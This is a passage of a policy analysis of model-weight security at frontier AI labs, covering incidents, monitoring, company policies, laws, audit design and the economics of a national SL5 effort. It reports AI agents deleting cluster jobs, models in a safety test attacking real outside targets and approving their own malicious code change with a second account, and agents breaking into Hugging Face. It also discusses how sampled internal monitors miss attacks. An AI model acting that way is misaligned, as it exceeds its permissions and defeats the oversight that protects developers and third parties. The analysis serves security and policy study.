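Besides the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed several failures in August that bear on whether it would notice an intruder. In one, described in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee's AI agents deleted computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Nobody was logging that employee's AI use, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agents were trying to delete only their own jobs but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but the monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

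An agent that only read files would have left no such obvious damage, and neither would a thief who copied the weights.

Anthropic also uses AI models to look for harmful behaviour in records of Claude's activity inside the company. In February it reported that an earlier version of this monitor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. But by August the company was checking only 0.2% of some internal traffic. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and sends 100 harmful requests through that traffic. Even if the monitor recognises 91% of the harmful requests it reads, it has about a 17% chance of catching any of them. Anthropic built this monitor to watch its own models, so other security systems might still catch the attacker.

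The same post describes a test that raises a doubt about two-person approval, which fails if one attacker controls both accounts. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access enabled. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a free software project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. To get around two-person approval at Anthropic, an attacker would need a second employee's physical key or control of a computer where that employee had logged in, which is much harder than registering a new account.

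A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. An ordinary operation by a leading state, which RAND classes as OC4, could use 100 people for a year, or more than 1,700 times as much labour. Anthropic's cooperation must have saved the METR researcher a lot of time, but the comparison still suggests that a state would find more weaknesses.

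### How Anthropic's commitments have changed

Anthropic sets its security standards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The first version, from September 2023, had a broader aim than the current one. Its goal for the ASL-3 tier was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed and states could succeed only at significant expense.

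In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered threats from insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic called this a precaution, as it had not established that the model needed the stronger protection. It warned that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

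The timing looks bad because the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. Outsiders still learn more from a narrow standard that a company meets than from a broad one that it quietly misses. But anyone who relied on the older promise lost an assurance about insiders, and an insider is one of the most likely ways for a state to get in.

Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, dropped the detailed lists of required controls as too rigid. A fixed list may force a company to maintain an outdated measure, but outsiders can check for a specified control far more easily than they can check whether a company is "highly protected". In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned improvements.

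Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had always expected some later safeguards, such as making models robust against misuse by states, to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would coordinate by the time models became that dangerous. A company probably can't fully protect itself against a top-priority state operation without such help, but that is a poor excuse for missing the parts of SL3 it can do alone, such as cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights.

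### OpenAI's training runs without the internet

OpenAI made its biggest announced change in autumn 2026. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. The company also says that its strongest models continually test the barriers, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

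OpenAI introduced these measures to contain its own models, but they should also help against thieves. An intruder on a training machine with no route to the internet has to move the weights through another part of the company first, which gives defenders another place to catch the theft. The 35-second stop helps less because it applies to what a model produces, and someone copying files directly may not need the model to produce anything.

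Removing live internet access falls far short of the isolated network that RAND requires at SL5. OpenAI still has to bring in data and software and send finished models to the online servers that answer customers. Its own agents also reached the company's research computers in July, so internal barriers matter as much as external ones.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July and took over two employees' accounts. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to the company's internal code. There is no comparable outside evidence about Anthropic. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the leading companies' secrets. This is convincing for source code and research ideas, which many employees can read, but not for weights, because nobody has shown how well the weights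 were protected from someone using those two accounts.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The other large developers have published less about how well their weight security works, but their 2025 policies show which attackers they were trying to stop. Companies often revise these policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the most specific because it used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google also wrote that it might not adopt these measures unless other companies did.

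The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The grades cover safety in general, so a high grade doesn't mean that a company's weights are secure. The table uses the grades for safety policies and for sharing information, because these bear most directly on whether outsiders can check a company's promises.

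| Company | Stated aim for protecting weights | Safety policies | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most non-state attackers, but not insiders who can get access to the weights (2026) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with dangerous abilities, and a halt to development at the most dangerous level until a security standard exists (2025) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do (2025) | C | B- |
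| Meta | Prevent theft of the most dangerous models as far as is technically and commercially practical (2025) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Stop a motivated non-state attacker (2025) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Publishes the weights of its main models | F | D- |

Only Google's policy recommends a security level meant to stop state attackers, and that recommendation does not show that Google has reached it. Google may be better protected than its rivals because it owns many of its data centres and designs its own AI chips, but it could also have weaknesses that outsiders have not found. The reported December ratings do not cover Google.

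DeepSeek's position is different because anyone can download its main models. It still has to protect its unreleased models, research and training machines. A foreign government might also want to alter a model before DeepSeek publishes it, since everyone who downloads the model would then get the altered version. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, the governments that might attack it include the United States.

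The Future of Life Institute also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier safety commitments. Most of the failures described above are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic publishes more. Ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would favor those that search for fewer failures or disclose fewer of the ones they find.

### What an audit can and cannot show

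Anthropic knows its own systems, but it has a commercial interest in how secure they appear and chooses what to publish. It has withheld caveats on six of its ten controls. The December ratings come from RAND, which does not share that interest, but Anthropic says RAND could not see inside the company. An auditor with full access and no stake in the result would avoid both problems.

Reviewers have already had some of this access. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR five passages removed from the public version of its February report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review covered the danger of AI automating research, not the theft of model weights. The same arrangement would let an auditor of weight security read the hidden caveats and say publicly whether they are serious, without giving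 attackers the details.

Reviewing documents is not enough, because a control can be documented and still fail in use. An audit would reveal more if testers tried to steal a stand-in for the model. The company could store a file of random numbers as large as its best model, protect it exactly like the real weights, and give the testers one employee's login. If they copy out 40 gigabytes before anyone notices, they have taken 2% of a 2-terabyte file. A thief who could compress the real weights 16-fold would have about a third of the model in the same 40 gigabytes.

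The testers probably would not have a state's stock of zero-days. Rather than wait for them to find one, the company should give them administrator rights on a machine, as if they had already used a zero-day exploit, and see how far they get. RAND similarly suggests testing each layer as if all the others had failed. The auditor should also start from suppliers' accounts and cloud providers' systems, because a test of only the main office would miss most of the places where the weights are.

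Insider threats need a separate test, such as having a trusted employee give colleagues a flimsy reason to approve access to the decoy file. If each colleague has a 30% chance of agreeing and the employee can ask five of them separately, the chance that at least one agrees is 83%. The obvious fix is to alert the security team after the first refusal. The auditor could also test recovery from sabotage by timing how long the company takes to rebuild a training run from offline backups.

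One theft of the decoy proves that a way in exists, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that the defences work. Even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the test can't confidently rule out a 14% chance of success per attempt, because an attacker with that chance would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, a state that tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The state might also bribe someone or tamper with a delivery, which testers usually aren't allowed to do.

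For this reason, an audit should not certify a company as safe from state attackers. The audit report can list which attacks the testers tried, how much time and access they had, what they obtained and how quickly the company noticed. It should also disclose who chose and paid the testers, because a testing firm that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient.

The results would also need a date. Faisal gives no dates for the reviews behind the December ratings, so those reviews may predate OpenAI's autumn changes. Companies also keep adding computing capacity, and each new data centre could hold a copy of the weights that the last audit did not cover.

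## Legal duties, government help and the dispute over cost

At first, AI companies set their own goals for protecting their weights. The European Union and California now have laws on the subject, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws explicitly requires protection against a foreign state, nor does any published U.S. federal rule.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Attackers it names | Who enforces it | Start |
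|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Give the model and its infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | EU AI Office; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
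| New York's RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | The same | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Get a licence before exporting certain models | None, since it covers only the company's own exports | Commerce Department | June 2026 |

### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning highly capable models whose failures could harm people across the EU. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article does not define "adequate". Developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by justifying other methods to the European Commission.

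Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), each signatory writes down which attackers its defences should stop. States can be included only as "other expected threat actors", and each company first decides whether to include them. A company whose model finds zero-days could hardly claim that it doesn't expect states to want the model, so the AI Office has grounds to object if the company leaves them out. The code is clearer about insiders, whom every signatory must include. Anthropic's published aim leaves out many insiders, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

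The code also lists security measures for companies, such as keeping a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights, encrypting the weights, and decrypting them only into temporary memory. Others are checking at least every six months who has access, running background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and looking for signs of tampering in training data. Most of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL2 and SL3. The code includes confidential computing, which RAND requires from SL4, only "as appropriate". A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

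Signatories must explain to the AI Office how their measures meet their goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The Office receives this report unredacted, unless a national security law requires redactions. It could therefore see details like those Anthropic has withheld from the public.

A model is exempt from the security commitment once some open-weight model is more capable. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. The exemption includes no method for comparing two models when one is better at hacking and the other at biology.

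Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines. A 2026 reform postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review. The Office has had its powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

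### Plans and incident reports in California and New York

California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by external parties, which would include foreign spies. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

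The law does make it riskier for companies to break their promises, because the attorney general can sue a company that departs from its plan or misleads the public about it. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more. Companies may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, which is reasonable but makes a plan harder to judge. They must update their plans at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

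The reporting rules have a large gap. Companies must tell California about a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, but only if the theft results in death or injury. A company would not have to report that a state had copied its model and used it for espionage.

An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have closed this gap by making the theft of weights itself reportable if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. The New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's narrower definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The European code seems stricter about what must be reported. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and this should cover the theft of a leading model.

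New York's law may still grow stronger because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and ask for more information. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Privately held AI companies must tell the office who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials notice a foreign government buying influence.

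### Federal measures in the United States

Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order ruled out compulsory licensing before a model's release. But by October the administration had an unpublished framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered. It may include requirements about weight security, but the public cannot check.

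Also in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Such controls limit where a company can send its model, but they don't prevent theft. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Developers also lose control once a state has stolen the weights.

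Bills introduced in 2026 could go further, though none seems to have become law. The American AI Security Act would impose mandatory requirements. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a congressman wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to that bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a third bill, under which NIST would write guidance against foreign distillation. That guidance might slow the copying of models through their public interfaces, but it would not address theft of the weights themselves.

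### What only a government can supply

A company can't legally tap a foreign spy agency's communications or recruit a source inside it, so warnings from such sources have to come from a government. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance, after deterrence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also recommended sharing threat information.

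Classified information is difficult to share with companies. A company needs staff with security clearances to receive it, and those staff may be unable to tell colleagues what they learned. For example, an engineer asked to replace thousands of network switches without being told why may reasonably object.

Governments can also check job applicants against intelligence files. Nevo's proposal for a national "sprint" to SL5, written for the American think tank IFP, would have two federal agencies develop screening for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. This might require exceptions to employment law, and the proposal cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Screening would be most useful against applicants already trained by a foreign intelligence service, and less useful against someone who was honest when hired but is recruited years later.

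Classified testing would fill a gap that commercial testers leave. Under the proposal, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's login. But if an agency gets in with a secret zero-day, it has to reveal the flaw before the company can fix it, and it then loses a tool it could have used abroad. Agencies may therefore hold back their best methods, so a company that passes the tests could still be vulnerable to a state that uses its own best methods.

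Counter-intelligence agencies can watch foreign spies before they approach an AI company, and a government can threaten consequences that a company can't. It is less clear how well such threats work. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and the United States imposed sanctions, but Iran's attacks on Albania continued. There might have been more attacks without these measures, but the case is poor evidence for deterrence.

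### The national sprint to SL5

IFP's proposal gives two reasons why companies won't spend enough on security on their own. First, a company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Second, companies compete closely, so one that spends heavily on security may fall behind those that don't. A rule for all American developers would solve the competition problem within the United States, but foreign rivals would not have to follow it.

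The White House would coordinate the programme over two to three years. Besides vetting and testing, agencies would map the supply chains of AI hardware and software, and fund tamper-resistant equipment and research into proving software secure. They would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a pilot site could host a model whose importance became clear only after training.

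The last stage is full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, much like its national laboratories. The proposal puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars but doesn't separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary AI data centre. The added cost of security may be much smaller than the total, because companies would buy chips and power anyway.

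IFP calls the aim "optionality", meaning that the country would develop the tools now and decide later when to use them. This answers some of the objections about slowing research, since nobody would have to work under SL5 rules until a model is important enough. However, the government would have to recognise such a model early enough for the company to move it into a secure building before a state steals it.

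Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that the federal government must treat these companies' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. It would be odd to expect a company to defeat another country's spy agencies alone. But a government that takes on this responsibility also needs some power to make companies comply, and a voluntary framework gives it little.

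Official standards are further behind. NIST is developing overlays that adapt the government's catalogue of security controls to AI. They are meant to cover model weights and include a set for AI developers. NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, by 20 October 2026 it had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline. It had also renamed the project, because a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The finished overlays will be voluntary unless a law or government contract requires them.

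### What strong security would prevent

The simplest reason to spend more on security is that a thief gets a model's dangerous abilities and can train away its refusals. A state that already has good hackers and its own AI laboratories might only work faster with a stolen model. A state with money but few specialists could gain much more, especially from an unreleased model that finds software flaws better than any model it can download.

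The usual reply is that such a state could wait a few months for an open-weight model. That is a good reply for ordinary commercial models but a weaker one for abilities that do harm quickly, because a model that finds zero-days is most useful before defenders have fixed them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed almost none of the vulnerabilities it had found, so even a three-month lead could have been valuable to a thief.

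Open-weight models also do not solve the problem of tampering. A hidden backdoor in a model that a hospital or an army relies on is just as dangerous whether the developer's rivals are two months or two years behind, so even a developer with no lead to protect needs to know that nobody has altered its weights.

Another argument for securing weights is that theft could undermine international agreements to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries could check that others were keeping to such limits. Many limits on how a model is used would require inspectors to monitor every running copy. Scher and Thiergart find it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. If someone steals a copy, inspectors can miss most of what the model does, even if they monitor the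 original perfectly.

They add that work on weight security has to start early because it takes years. No such agreement exists, and perhaps none ever will, which lowers the value of preparing. But if governments wait to start until they have agreed on limits, they could spend years with no reliable way to check them. The inspectors might also come from the country whose spies the building is meant to keep out. The two sides would therefore need equipment that lets inspectors check what a machine is doing without reading the weights, and most of it is not ready. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she has a professional stake in this kind of security, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

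### Money, research and state power

Strong security is expensive, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much it would slow research. A company could reduce the expense and delay by applying the strictest rules only to its best models. This may help less than it seems to, because those are the models its researchers, including safety researchers, most want to study.

Government help brings companies closer to intelligence agencies. An agency that tests a company's defences learns where they are weak, and one that vets staff can influence whom the company hires. Foreign customers may trust the company less, and foreign researchers may be shut out of its best work. Threat warnings carry fewer of these risks, because an agency can tell a company about a planned attack without seeing the company's weights. Government-owned data centres carry the most, since the government would control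 the machines that run the models.

Scher and Thiergart also describe how security could concentrate power. If the United States combined very strong weight security with export controls on chips, it might keep its lead and control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, without an agreement with other countries. Some people would welcome that outcome, but anyone worried about a government or a few executives having too much power has reason to fear it.

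But weak security is a poor remedy for that problem. A spy agency that steals a model doesn't share it with the public, so theft adds one secretive owner to the few that already exist. Courts, legislators and independent auditors are better checks on a developer. Whistleblowers are another, although strict compartmentalisation means fewer people can notice abuse. California's law protects employees who report a serious danger only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A country that adopts SL5 should probably protect a wider group.

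### How many months security protects

Whether security is worthwhile depends heavily on how soon rivals would catch up without stealing anything. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a model. Under the developer's present security, a rival state has an 80% chance of stealing the model a month after it is finished. Strong security cuts that chance to 20% but slows research, delaying the model. The developer's lead lasts one month if the state steals the model, and otherwise lasts until the state catches up on its own.

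expected lead = chance of theft × 1 month + chance of no theft × (catch-up time − delay)

With present security and a rival that needs 12 months to catch up, this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12, or 3.2 months. The table compares that rival with one that needs four months. Twelve months is slightly longer than the gap Bengio and colleagues estimated between the best closed and open models. The four-month figure assumes that open-weight models and distillation close the gap quickly. The other numbers are invented.

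| | Rivals catch up in 12 months | Rivals catch up in 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Present security | 3.2 months of lead | 1.6 months |
| Strong security, research 10% slower (1.3 months' delay) | 8.7 months | 2.3 months |
| Strong security, research 20% slower (3 months' delay) | 7.4 months | 1.0 month |

On these assumptions, strong security is clearly worthwhile against slow rivals unless it delays the model by more than about eight months. Against fast rivals, it gains less than a month at best and does more harm than good if it delays the model by more than about two months.

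Sceptics are therefore right that strict security can shorten a company's lead by more than it protects. But security still has value despite distillation. If rivals catch up in four months mainly because they train on American models' answers, limiting distillation would lengthen the lead and make the weights more worth guarding. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. If the committee is wrong and Chinese companies would have advanced nearly as fast without it, American companies have less to gain from limiting distillation or guarding their weights.

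The calculation leaves out tampering and the theft of research ideas, and stolen ideas could help a rival with every later model. It also treats all models alike. The case for strict security is strongest for an unreleased model with unusual abilities, such as those used to find the encryption weaknesses announced in December. Rivals would probably take longer to match such a model because they can't distil one they can't use. A small group of researchers could work with it at one of IFP's pilot sites, while the company kept its ordinary products under lighter rules.
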